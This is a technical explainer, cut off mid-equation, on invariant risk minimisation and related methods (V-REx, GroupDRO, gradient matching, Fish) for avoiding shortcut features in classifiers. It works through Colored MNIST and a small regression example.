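# Invariant risk minimisation and related penalties against shortcut features: how they work, how they are connected, and what happens when they are combined

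## What is a shortcut feature, and why does ordinary training learn it?

A shortcut feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but stops predicting it, or predicts the opposite, in data from elsewhere. The usual example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by sorting green landscapes from beige ones. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and related methods are designed to prevent this by training on data from several sources, where the proportion of cows shown on grass varies, and penalising the classifier for relying on features whose relationship to the label changes between sources.

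*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced IRM, used the cows as a thought experiment, but the problem also occurs in applications where it can do harm. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, describes pneumonia-detection networks that often relied on metal tokens visible in the chest X-rays of different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease.

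### Domains, risk and features

A domain is one source or setting of data with its own distribution: the photographs from one country, say, or the X-rays from one hospital. Many papers say "environment" for the same thing. Domain *e* has a joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y, and the risk of a predictor *f* on that domain is its expected loss there:

Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction lies from the true label. Training supplies a few domains. The aim is a predictor that also works on the others, which Arjovsky and colleagues express as making the largest Rᵉ(f) over all possible domains as small as possible.

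Nobody can measure a maximum over all possible domains, so experimenters report substitutes for it. One is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on a domain not used in training. Another is worst-group accuracy, which doesn't require a new domain. The experimenter groups the data by label and shortcut together (cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, camels on sand) and reports the lowest accuracy among the groups. This can be far below average accuracy. If 95% of the photographs in every class have the expected background and a classifier uses only the background, its average accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is zero.

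We can split a predictor f into a featuriser Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction, so that f(X) = w(Φ(X)). A feature is invariant if its relation to the label is the same in every domain considered. For the common loss functions, this means that the average label among inputs with a given feature value, E[Y | Φ(X) = h], does not depend on the domain. The outline of a cow is plausibly invariant, while the colour of the ground is not. An invariant feature is not necessarily useful, since even a feature that takes the same value for every image can be invariant, and it does not help predict the label.

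### Why the pooled loss favours any predictive feature

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data from all training domains and minimises the average loss. This loss does not depend on which domain an example came from, so ERM cannot distinguish correlations that are stable across domains from ones that are not. Any feature that adds information about the label lowers the loss.

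Arjovsky and colleagues give a small regression problem that shows how much a shortcut feature can lower training error. The cause X₁ is random noise with variance σ², the target Y is X₁ plus further noise of variance σ², and the effect X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A least-squares fit on both inputs puts a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the effect, or about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first domain and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. These weights change with the domain, and they become useless in a domain where something other than Y sets X₂. A fit on X₁ alone has a weight of exactly 1 in every domain. But its mean squared error in the domain with σ² = 10 is 10, against 0.91 for the fit on both inputs, so minimising the pooled loss will never select it.

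More data of the same kind does not change this, because least squares converges to the weights above as the sample grows. A larger sample only estimates them more precisely. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, makes the general point that further examples from the same distribution may only reinforce a bias. A held-out test set drawn at random from the same pool does not reveal the problem either, since the shortcut works there too. ERM still meets its theoretical guarantee. Arjovsky (2019), in his doctoral thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, points out that no method can asymptotically beat it on new data from the training distribution without assuming something about that distribution.

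The cow example is different because the shape of a cow predicts the label perfectly, while a green background predicts it only most of the time. Arjovsky therefore concedes in his thesis that ERM would eventually rely on shape if the domains covered the same range of images and both the number of examples and the capacity of the model grew without limit. Real training runs are far from that limit, and networks often have more parameters than examples. Lopez-Paz hypothesises that the network instead quickly finds a simple rule for the majority of examples (green means cow) and memorises the minority that contradict it. Training error then reaches zero, so the loss does little more to push the network towards shape.

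This is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with what Jiang and colleagues review as simplicity bias: networks fit the easiest predictive pattern first, and can ignore a more informative feature altogether if a simpler one is available. A network may therefore learn a shortcut for two separate reasons. The shortcut may improve the best possible prediction on the training distribution, or it may only be easier to learn from a finite sample. In the second case, more data would help in principle, though perhaps only in quantities that no one has.

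Differences between domains could expose the shortcut, but common practice discards them. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the handwritten digits in the NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST, the popular benchmark derived from it, carefully shuffled the writers together. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference is evidence that grass is not part of being a cow, and shuffling the photographs together removes that evidence.

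### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a task called Colored MNIST to test whether a method can use such evidence. It has become the standard first test for invariance methods.

1. Take the greyscale digit images of MNIST and give each a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 25%. The outcome is the final label, which the network has to predict.
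3. Copy the final label into a colour code, and flip the code with a probability that depends on the domain: 20% in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain.
4. Paint the image red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The accuracy of a rule that uses only one of the two features follows directly.

| | Training domain A | Training domain B | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
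| Colour code flipped | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Accuracy from colour alone | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy from shape alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With training domains of equal size, colour alone predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. Shape alone is right 75% of the time in every domain. Using both does not improve training accuracy, because colour is more often right when the two disagree. The best rule on the pooled training data therefore always follows colour.

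Without the label flips in step 2, shape would predict the label perfectly, and colour would only be an easy shortcut, as in the cow example. Because colour is assigned from the label after the flips, it carries information about the label that the digit's shape does not. ERM should therefore rely on colour at any sample size. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small network with ERM, it did rely mostly on colour, reaching 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. The excess over 85% in training can only come from memorising individual images, and the excess over 10% in the test domain means that the network's predictions did not match the colour on every image. The same training on greyscale copies gave 73.5% and 73.0%, close to the ceiling of 75% for any rule that ignores colour. IRM, trained on the coloured images, reached 66.9% in the test domain.

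### The two-bit problem

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) replaces the images in Colored MNIST with two binary inputs, X₁ for shape and X₂ for colour. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a copy of Y whose sign is sometimes flipped. X₁ is flipped with probability α, which is the same in every domain, and X₂ with probability β, which varies by domain. Colored MNIST corresponds to α = 0.25, with β = 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training domains and 0.9 in the test domain.

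Since the inputs take only four combinations of values, one can work out by hand what a training method converges to. Under the squared loss, ERM predicts the average label for each combination in the pooled data, where β averages 0.15. When both inputs are +1, the probability that Y is +1 is

(0.75 × 0.85) / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) ≈ 0.944,

and the average label is 0.89. When X₁ is +1 and X₂ is −1, the same calculation gives −0.31. The sign of the prediction thus always follows X₂, and in the test domain it is wrong 90% of the time.

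Kamath and colleagues use half the squared error as the loss. On the test domain, ERM's predictor has a loss of 0.985, more than the 0.5 of a predictor that always outputs zero. The best predictor that ignores colour, 0.5 × X₁, has a loss of 0.375 in every domain. If β may take any value between 0 and 1, that predictor and the constant zero are the only invariant ones.

### Where shortcuts come from

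Colour in Colored MNIST depends on the label by design, but a feature can become correlated with a label in other ways. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) separate three mechanisms in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*.

- **The label causes the shortcut.** Colored MNIST is of this kind. In a text version, Grunenwald and colleagues scatter the word "moon" or "sun" through book reviews according to whether the review's label is "helpful".
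- **A common cause produces both.** Suppose that one hospital treats more pneumonia than another and also marks its X-rays with a metal token. The token then predicts pneumonia, though neither brings about the other.
- **Selection of the sample creates the link.** Cows do not make grass green. The photographs that people happened to collect contain too few cows on sand, and Arjovsky and colleagues accordingly put the example down to selection bias.

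The mechanism affects which of the two reasons for learning a shortcut applies. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) contains a variant of Colored MNIST for each mechanism. In the selection variant, a coin toss sets each digit's colour, and the sampling then keeps or drops the image with a probability that depends on whether colour and label agree, so the two are correlated in the sample. But if the digit determines the label without noise, colour adds no information about the label once the digit is known, and the relation between the whole image and the label stays the same across domains. Given enough data, ERM could in principle ignore the colour in this variant, but not in the original Colored MNIST. The mechanism may matter less for IRM, since Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM improved OOD accuracy under all three mechanisms in their text experiments.

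### What each kind of defence needs to be told

Every defence against shortcuts needs either information beyond the inputs and labels or an assumption in its place. Older domain adaptation techniques generally need unlabelled data from the new domain, or knowledge of which variable to rebalance. Defences that don't use data from the test domain can be grouped by the annotation they require.

IRM and the other invariance penalties (terms added to the loss that grow when some chosen quantity differs between training domains) need domain labels, such as the hospital or country each example came from, but no one has to identify the shortcut. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), which minimises the highest loss among the groups, needs more information when each group is a combination of label and shortcut. If the shortcut is the background of a photograph, for example, annotators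 have to mark the background of every training photograph, so they must already know that it is the shortcut.

Other methods need neither kind of label. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary ERM model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples that the first model got wrong, in the hope that these are mostly cows on sand. Learning from Failure (LfF) uses a deliberately biased model to find such examples. It assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the features one wants. Where that assumption is false, the biased model's mistakes do not reliably identify the examples that contradict the shortcut.

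Domain labels are often easy to get, because records of where data came from tend to exist already. A good split into domains changes the strength of the shortcut and leaves the invariant feature alone. Colored MNIST is built this way: colour predicts the label with 80% accuracy in one training domain and 90% in the other, while shape predicts it with 75% accuracy in both. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random halves of one dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them doesn't help identify the shortcut. They add that splitting by an arbitrary variable can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariant relation.

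## How does invariant risk minimisation work?

IRM grew out of invariant causal prediction (ICP), a statistical method for finding causes that Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The direct causes of a quantity Y predict it in the same way however the rest of the system changes, provided that nothing interferes with Y itself. To find these causes, ICP takes a table of measured variables from several domains and looks for the variables whose relation to Y is the same in all of them.

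1. Take every subset of the input variables, including the empty one.
2. For each subset, test the hypothesis that a linear regression of Y on it has the same coefficients in every domain and leaves errors with the same distribution.
3. Output the variables that belong to every subset the test did not reject.

Peters and colleagues applied this to gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more in the knockout data than in data from undisturbed cells, so the empty subset fails the test. After regressing it on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the errors no longer differ significantly between the two kinds of data, so the second gene is a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

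If the test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then ICP's output includes a variable outside the true set of causes with probability at most α, because this can only happen if the test rejects the true set. However, ICP is conservative. With a single domain, there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and ICP identifies no causes.

### The regression example

The regression problem from the previous section shows how the test works and where it is too strict. In that problem, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. We write s for σ², the variance that changes between domains. Besides the regressions already worked out, the table includes one on X₂ alone, which has a coefficient of s/(s + ½), and one on no input.

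| Inputs | Coefficients, s = 10 | Coefficients, s = 20 | Error variance, s = 10 | Error variance, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 | 40 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 | 0.952 |

Only the regression on X₁ has the same coefficient across domains. But its errors have twice the variance in the second domain, so with enough data ICP rejects this subset along with the other three. IRM requires only that the average of Y for a given feature value agree across domains, so the noise around that average may vary.

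ICP is also unsuitable for images, for three reasons that Arjovsky gives in his thesis. First, it requires too much computation. The number of subsets doubles with every added variable, and a digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables and therefore about 10²³⁶ subsets. Second, if the data fit the assumptions only roughly, the hypothesis tests can lead ICP to reject every subset, even when a roughly invariant predictor exists and would be useful. Third, and most important according to Arjovsky, ICP can only choose among the variables it receives. No pixel causes the label "cow", and the same pixel may show hide in one photograph and grass in the next, so no subset of pixels represents shape, and a method for images has to learn its features from the pixels.

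### The two-level problem

IRM does this by searching for a featuriser Φ instead of a subset. Arjovsky and colleagues state the objective as

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w ∈ arg min Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all w̄, for every training domain e.

Here w ∘ Φ is the whole predictor, made up of the featuriser Φ and the classifier w, and Rᵉ is its risk on domain e. The sum runs over the training domains, so the first line is much the same as ERM. In the second line, w̄ is any classifier that uses the same features, and "arg min" is the set of classifiers with the lowest risk in domain e. The constraint requires the same w to achieve the lowest risk in every training domain. The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation.

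Colored MNIST shows what the constraint excludes. If the loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the true label, the best classifier on any set of features outputs the frequency of each label given those features. If Φ extracts only colour, the best classifier gives the label that matches the colour a probability of 80% in training domain A and 90% in domain B. No single w is optimal in both, so the constraint rules out this featuriser. It also rules out a Φ that extracts colour and shape together, since the best probability when the two agree is 92% in A and 96% in B. Shape alone gives 75% in both domains and a constant feature gives 50%, so both features satisfy the constraint. Minimising the sum of risks then selects shape, which has a loss of 0.56 per domain, against 0.69 for the constant feature.

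When the loss is cross-entropy and w is unrestricted, Lopez-Paz writes the constraint as conditional independence between Y and the domain given Φ(X). For example, once the features of an X-ray are known, learning which hospital it came from adds no information about the diagnosis.

### From the two-level problem to IRMv1

Enforcing the constraint directly takes a lot of computation, because each change to Φ would require training a new classifier to its optimum in every domain. In IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty that ordinary gradient descent can minimise.

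They begin by restricting w to linear classifiers. Under the squared loss, the optimal classifier in domain e then has a formula,

wᵉ = E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ(X)Y],

where both averages are over domain e. An obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and wᵉ, but it behaves badly. Take Φ(X) = (X₁, cX₂) in the regression example and w = (1, 0), so that c controls how much of the shortcut reaches the features. For any c other than zero, the squared distance is (s/(s + 1))² × (1 + 1/c²). With s = 10 this comes to 0.83 at c = 10, 1.65 at c = 1 and 83 at c = 0.1, and then it drops to zero at exactly c = 0. Gradient descent would move away from the invariant solution.

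Multiplying through by the matrix removes the inverse and gives a smooth alternative,

‖E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]w − E[Φ(X)Y]‖²,

which equals c²s² in the example and falls steadily to zero as c does. Apart from a factor of two, the vector inside the norm is the gradient of the risk with respect to w.

The next step is to hold the classifier w fixed. If training can change both w and the featuriser Φ, it can multiply Φ by a small number and divide w by the same number. This leaves the predictions unchanged and drives the penalty towards zero without making anything invariant. Fixing w prevents this, and Φ can still make up for any invertible change in the classifier.

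Arjovsky and colleagues prove that for linear predictors the classifier w can be a single number. If the risks are convex and differentiable, one can split a linear predictor v into a featuriser Φ and a classifier that is optimal in every domain if and only if vᵀ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every domain. This product is the rate at which the risk changes as one scales the whole predictor. Φ can therefore output the prediction itself, with w fixed at 1.

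With w fixed, the constraint reduces to a slope. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, write this intermediate problem out separately: minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(Φ), subject to the derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w being zero at w = 1 in every training domain. For a convex loss, a zero slope means that no other multiple of Φ does better. IRMv1 then softens the constraint by squaring the slope and adding it to the loss with a penalty weight λ:

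minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

A network with several outputs multiplies all of them by the same w. Setting λ to zero recovers ERM for domains of equal size.

### What the penalty measures

In classification, Φ outputs a logit, a raw score that a fixed function converts into a probability. Multiplying the logit by a number above 1 makes the predictions more confident, and a positive number below 1 makes them less confident. The slope in a domain is therefore nonzero when the model would do better there if all its predictions were more confident, or all less confident.

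A classifier that fits colour alone to the pooled Colored MNIST data gives the label matching the colour a probability of 85%, which is too high for domain A and too low for domain B. The slope of the loss with respect to the predictor's scale is therefore +0.087 in A and −0.087 in B. These slopes cancel in the pooled loss, so ERM leaves the scale unchanged. IRMv1 squares each slope before adding them, so they do not cancel. A classifier that uses shape alone, and gives the label matching the shape a probability of 75%, has a slope of zero in both domains.

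The regression example is simple enough to find every linear predictor aX₁ + bX₂ with no penalty. The slope in a domain with variance s is

2[s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²].

This can be zero at both s = 10 and s = 20 only if b = 0, and then a must be 0 or 1. The summed squared error is 60 for a = 0 and 30 for a = 1, so minimising the ordinary loss selects a = 1, the regression on X₁.

That solution is exact only in the limit of large λ. For smaller values, the minimum keeps some of the shortcut because this lowers the ordinary loss. The penalty also becomes very flat near the invariant solution, shrinking in proportion to b⁴ for the best choice of a. At λ = 1,000 the minimum still has b ≈ 0.24, and at λ = 100,000 it has b ≈ 0.055. Large penalty weights are therefore normal. The example program that Arjovsky and colleagues published for this kind of regression multiplies the ordinary loss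 by 10⁻⁵, which is equivalent to λ = 100,000.

### The training loop

IRMv1 needs only a small change to an ordinary training program. The version below starts with a warm-up period, in which λ is small and training resembles ERM.

```
initialise the network Φ
for each training step t:
    if t is within the warm-up:  λ_t = small value
    else:                        λ_t = λ
    loss = 0
    penalty = 0
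    for each training domain e:
        draw two independent batches, A and B, from e
        g_A = slope in w of the mean loss of w·Φ on A, at w = 1
        g_B = slope in w of the mean loss of w·Φ on B, at w = 1
        loss    = loss + mean loss of Φ on A and B together
        penalty = penalty + g_A × g_B
    change Φ by one gradient step on  loss + λ_t × penalty
```

Squaring a slope measured on one batch would bias the penalty, because it would add the variance of the slope's random error. Multiplying slopes measured on two independent batches avoids this, since their product equals the square of the true slope on average. The gradient step also differentiates g_A and g_B, which are themselves derivatives, so the program must be able to compute second derivatives.

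The warm-up matters because a predictor that always outputs zero has no penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues show that in the linear case the penalty-free predictors can form several disconnected pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor. The objective is therefore not convex, and the result depends on where training starts. A large λ from the first step could keep the network close to the zero predictor before it has learned any useful features, but a long warm-up gives it time to learn the shortcut. Chen and colleagues report that it often takes considerable effort to tune the number of warm-up epochs and λ in IRMv1. A penalty that is too weak does not enforce invariance, and one that is too strong prevents the network from learning all the features it needs.

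### The first experiments

The original results on Colored MNIST, from 2019, are means and standard deviations over ten runs. The last two rows are theoretical values.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

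IRM lowered training accuracy by about 17 points and raised accuracy in the test domain by about 50. Its test accuracy was still six points below that of the greyscale network, which cannot use colour, and its results varied more between runs. The four-point gap between its training and test accuracy suggests that it still used colour to some extent. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the network was least invariant at extreme logits, and they suspected that this was because there were few examples there.

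They also concede that IRM is not the only method suited to Colored MNIST. All its domains have the same mix of digits and the same label frequencies, so a method that matches the distribution of features within each label could in principle solve it equally well.

A second experiment compared IRM with ICP and ERM on an enlarged version of the regression problem, with ten causes, ten effects and three training domains. Some of its eight variants had hidden common causes, and some scrambled the inputs so that no single input was a cause or an effect. IRM estimated the coefficients most accurately in all eight, and in most cases its error was orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP, which is cautious by design, tended to reject most variables, so it gave little weight to the effects but also missed true causes.

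### What the original theorem guarantees

A predictor that is invariant across the training domains need not be invariant elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it will be for a class of linear problems, under these conditions:

- The label is a linear function of some hidden variables Z₁, plus noise that has mean zero and is independent of Z₁.
- The input X is a linear mixture of Z₁ and other hidden variables Z₂, which may be correlated with Z₁ and with the noise in any way.
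- Some linear map recovers Z₁ from X.
- The featuriser is linear. If X has d dimensions and the featuriser keeps r independent directions of it, there are more than d − r + d/r training domains.
- The training domains differ enough that they do not all impose the same restrictions on the solution.

Under these conditions, a featuriser that satisfies the IRM constraint in the training domains also satisfies it in every domain that follows the same model. This result does not require Gaussian data, a known causal graph or knowledge of what was changed between domains. The condition on the set of training domains is mild, since Arjovsky and colleagues show that it fails only for exceptional combinations of domains.

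The condition on the number of domains is much harder to satisfy. With d = 100 and r = 10, the theorem requires more than 100 domains, and with r = 50 it requires more than 52. Some problems can be solved with fewer domains than the theorem requires. In the regression example, d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires four domains, but two were enough above. The theorem also assumes exact averages, which a finite sample can only estimate, and it does not show that gradient descent will find a solution.

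Arjovsky's thesis contains a similar result for nonlinear featurisers, in which the number of domains must exceed the number of parameters divided by the number of features. A network with a million parameters and 100 features would need more than 10,000 domains. He describes the result as mostly illustrative because he could not show that its diversity condition normally holds.

He also proves that two domains suffice for a family of problems that includes Colored MNIST. In this family, a hidden cause determines a binary label, except for random flips at a fixed rate. The label determines a binary effect, except for random flips at a rate that varies by domain. Both the cause and the effect can be recovered from the input. For almost any two flip rates, every featuriser that gives an invariant predictor discards the effect, however flexible the network is. But the proof requires E[Y | Φ(X)]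 to match exactly across domains. IRMv1 imposes the weaker condition that rescaling the output would not help. Kamath and colleagues later showed that predictors that still use the shortcut can satisfy this condition.

### A wider argument for invariance

In November 2026 Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, defended invariance on more general grounds. He argued that we should judge whether a statement is true by its invariance across relevant changes of setting, not by its probability under one distribution. If a corpus repeats often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a language model trained to maximise likelihood will assign the statement a high probability. A person would reject it because newspapers, teachers and encyclopaedias contradict it. Lopez-Paz draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined objective facts as those invariant under all admissible transformations.

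This is a philosophical argument, and Lopez-Paz offers no experiment to support it. He acknowledges that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited. He attributes this partly to the difficulty of the optimisation and partly to the labels, each of which carries only a few bits of information about the mechanism a model should learn. He suggests that invariance may be easier to find in the answers of language models, which are long and can include reasoning. He proposes that a model list perspectives that might change the answer to a question, answer from each, and extract what the answers have in common. If they share nothing, the model should abstain.

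Like IRM, the proposal requires someone to choose the domains, and Lopez-Paz accepts that there is no general recipe for doing so. Having the model choose its own perspectives may expose answers that depend on how a question was framed, but he notes that it cannot expose an error that runs through the whole training corpus. Finding such an error would take other models, retrieved documents or experiments in the world.

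## What do the other penalties require to be equal across domains?

IRMv1 compares domains by a single number, the slope of each domain's risk as the predictor's scale changes. Other methods compute a different statistic of the model on each training domain and add λ times its variation between domains to the ordinary loss. The statistic may be the risk, its gradient, or the distribution of the features. GroupDRO and IRM Games have no penalty, but they also compute a separate loss for each domain.

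### Risks

V-REx (variance risk extrapolation) uses the plainest statistic. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed to minimise

Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + λ × Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f)),

where m is the number of training domains. At each step, the program draws a batch from every domain, averages the loss on each batch and takes the variance of the m averages. This costs almost nothing and, unlike IRMv1, needs no second derivatives.

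In Colored MNIST, a classifier that assigns 85% probability to the label matching the colour has a cross-entropy risk of 0.509 in training domain A and 0.336 in B. The best classifier on shape alone has a risk of 0.562 in both. The colour classifier's summed risk is 0.28 lower, but its risks have a variance of 0.0075, so V-REx favours the shape classifier over this one when λ exceeds about 37. The gradient of the V-REx objective weights the gradient of domain e's risk by 1 + 2λ(Rᵉ − R̄)/m, where R̄ is the average risk. For the colour classifier, the weight on domain B becomes negative when λ exceeds about 12, and gradient descent then raises the loss in B. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that this is counter-intuitive, but argue that it can be necessary for good OOD accuracy.

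GroupDRO, by contrast, minimises only the highest risk, which is the maximum of Rᵏ(f) over the groups k. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group afresh at every step, was unstable in some settings. They instead keep a weight qₖ for each group, with the weights summing to 1:

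1. Draw a group k at random, and a batch from it.
2. Multiply qₖ by exp(η × loss on the batch), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the batch's loss multiplied by qₖ.

Groups with high loss thus gain weight gradually. The run time differs from that of ordinary training by less than 5%.

GroupDRO learns different predictors depending on how the groups are defined. If the groups are the two training domains of Colored MNIST, domain A is the harder one, so the solution is the predictor that fits A best. This predictor follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree, and its risks are 0.415 in A and 0.308 in B. Shape alone is worse, with a risk of 0.562 in both domains. Krueger and colleagues measured 22.3% accuracy in the test domain with these groups, against 17.1% for ERM. If the groups are instead the four combinations of label and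 colour, shape has a risk of 0.562 in every group. No predictor has a lower worst-group risk, because colour does not help predict the label in an equal mixture of the four groups. GroupDRO therefore selects shape, but only if every training image is labelled with its colour.

Large networks can drive the training loss of every group to zero, which leaves GroupDRO with nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA, a collection of face photographs in which hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut. With standard settings, ERM and GroupDRO both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a penalty on the size of the weights 1,000 times the usual strength, GroupDRO reached 86.7% while ERM fell to 37.8%. On a language task, a stronger weight penalty didn't help, but stopping training early did. Small groups also overfit more, so Sagawa and colleagues tried adding C/√nₖ to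 each group's loss, where nₖ is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by about three points.

The minimax form of risk extrapolation, MM-REx, starts from the domain version of GroupDRO. The highest risk is also the largest weighted average Σₑ qₑRᵉ that one can form with non-negative weights summing to 1. MM-REx lets the weights go below zero, down to a limit q_min:

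max Σₑ qₑRᵉ = (1 − m·q_min) × maxₑ Rᵉ + q_min × Σₑ Rᵉ.

Negative weights extend the differences between training domains beyond the range of the data. In Colored MNIST, a weight of 4 on domain A and −3 on B gives the risk in a domain where the colour code flips 4 × 20% − 3 × 10% = 50% of the time. Colour is useless there, so a minimum weight, q_min, of −3 is enough for MM-REx to select shape. Weights of 8 and −7 reproduce the test domain, where the flip rate is 90%. Swapping those two weights gives a flip rate of −60%, and Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some extrapolated domains are impossible in this way. MM-REx requires exactly equal risks as q_min falls without limit, and so does V-REx as λ grows. Krueger and colleagues recommend V-REx because it was simpler and more stable.

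The case for equal risks includes a theorem about linear systems with Gaussian noise. Suppose that, for each input variable, there are three domains in which an experimenter has fixed that variable, at a different value in each. Then only the true causal coefficients have the same mean squared error in every domain. If the coefficient on a variable is wrong, the error is a quadratic function of the variable's fixed value, so it can be equal at no more than two of the three values.

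On the original Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test domain, IRM 66.9% and MM-REx 66.1%. All three were tuned on the test domain. V-REx's lead over IRM grew when Krueger and colleagues introduced covariate shift, a change in the inputs alone, by varying the mix of digits or shades between training domains. Under strong shifts, IRM never beat chance in a search over 340 settings. V-REx was also hard to tune, beating chance in only 2% to 24% of trials, depending on the variant.

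Equal risk is the wrong requirement when some domains are noisier than others. In the regression example, a predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has a mean squared error of

s[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²

in a domain with variance s. This is the same at s = 10 and s = 20 only if b = 1 and a = 0, which is the shortcut X₂ alone, with an error of 1 in both domains. The causal predictor X₁ has errors of 10 and 20, so V-REx ranks it below the shortcut at every λ. Krueger and colleagues found in their own experiments that V-REx did poorly on tasks of this kind, where IRM succeeded. They explain that the penalty cannot distinguish a domain that the model has underfitted from one whose labels are inherently noisy. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, also objected that V-REx lacked a theoretical account of what its penalty does, and they proposed a slightly changed penalty with a rule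 for setting its weight.

### Gradients

Matching gradients is a stricter requirement than matching risks. Let θ be the network's weights and gₑ the gradient of domain e's risk with respect to θ, a vector with one entry per weight. At the end of ordinary training, these gradients sum to nearly zero, but each may still be large and they may point in opposite directions, like the slopes of +0.087 and −0.087 for the colour classifier in Colored MNIST.

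Inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA) penalises the variance of the gradients across domains, which for two domains is proportional to ‖g_A − g_B‖². *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) introduced the method. It models the relation between features and label in one domain as the shared network after one gradient step on that domain's data. If the relation is invariant, every domain should produce the same adapted network, and equal gradients guarantee that.

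Koyama and Yamaguchi also give a condition under which an invariant feature yields the best worst-case predictor. For every possible domain, there must be a modified version in which the whole input carries no more information about the label than the feature does. Their example is a dog photographed on grass. The condition holds if the same dog could be photographed in the same light in front of a green screen, because the background would then add no information about the label beyond the animal's appearance. If every possible domain shows animals in their natural habitat, the background always helps and appearance alone is not optimal. This argument supports looking for invariant features in general, and IGA is only one way to do so. IGA's penalty takes a lot of computation, because minimising a function of the gradients requires second derivatives through the whole network.

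Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, point out a gap in IGA. If the ERM solution happens to be optimal in every training domain, all the gradients there are zero, their variance is zero, and IGA has no reason to leave it. Shi and colleagues reward agreement in direction instead. Their objective is

(ordinary loss) − λ × (average of gᵢ · gⱼ over all pairs of domains).

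A positive inner product gᵢ · gⱼ means that a small gradient step on domain i also lowers the loss on domain j. The inner product grows with the gradients' length as well as their agreement, so Shi and colleagues had to normalise it when optimising it directly to keep the gradients from exploding.

One demonstration of the idea uses a linear problem with four binary inputs. Half of the examples have all inputs at zero and the label 0. In another 40%, the label is 1 and the first input is on, along with one other input that differs between domains. In the remaining 10%, only the first input is on, and the label is 1 in 30% of these. The first input alone predicts the label with 93% accuracy in every domain. ERM relied on the inputs specific to the two training domains and scored 97% in training and 57% in the test. The gradient objective scored 93% in both.

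Direct optimisation again needs second derivatives. Fish, the algorithm that Shi and colleagues recommend, avoids them:

1. Copy the weights θ.
2. Go through the domains in random order, and for each one take an ordinary gradient step of size α on the copy.
3. Move θ a fraction of the way towards the copy.

Two domains are enough to see why this works. The step on domain 2 uses a gradient measured after the step on domain 1, and the difference between that gradient and g₂ depends on how g₂ changes in the direction of g₁. Averaged over both orders, the copy moves by

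−α(g₁ + g₂) + (α²/2) ∇(g₁ · g₂),

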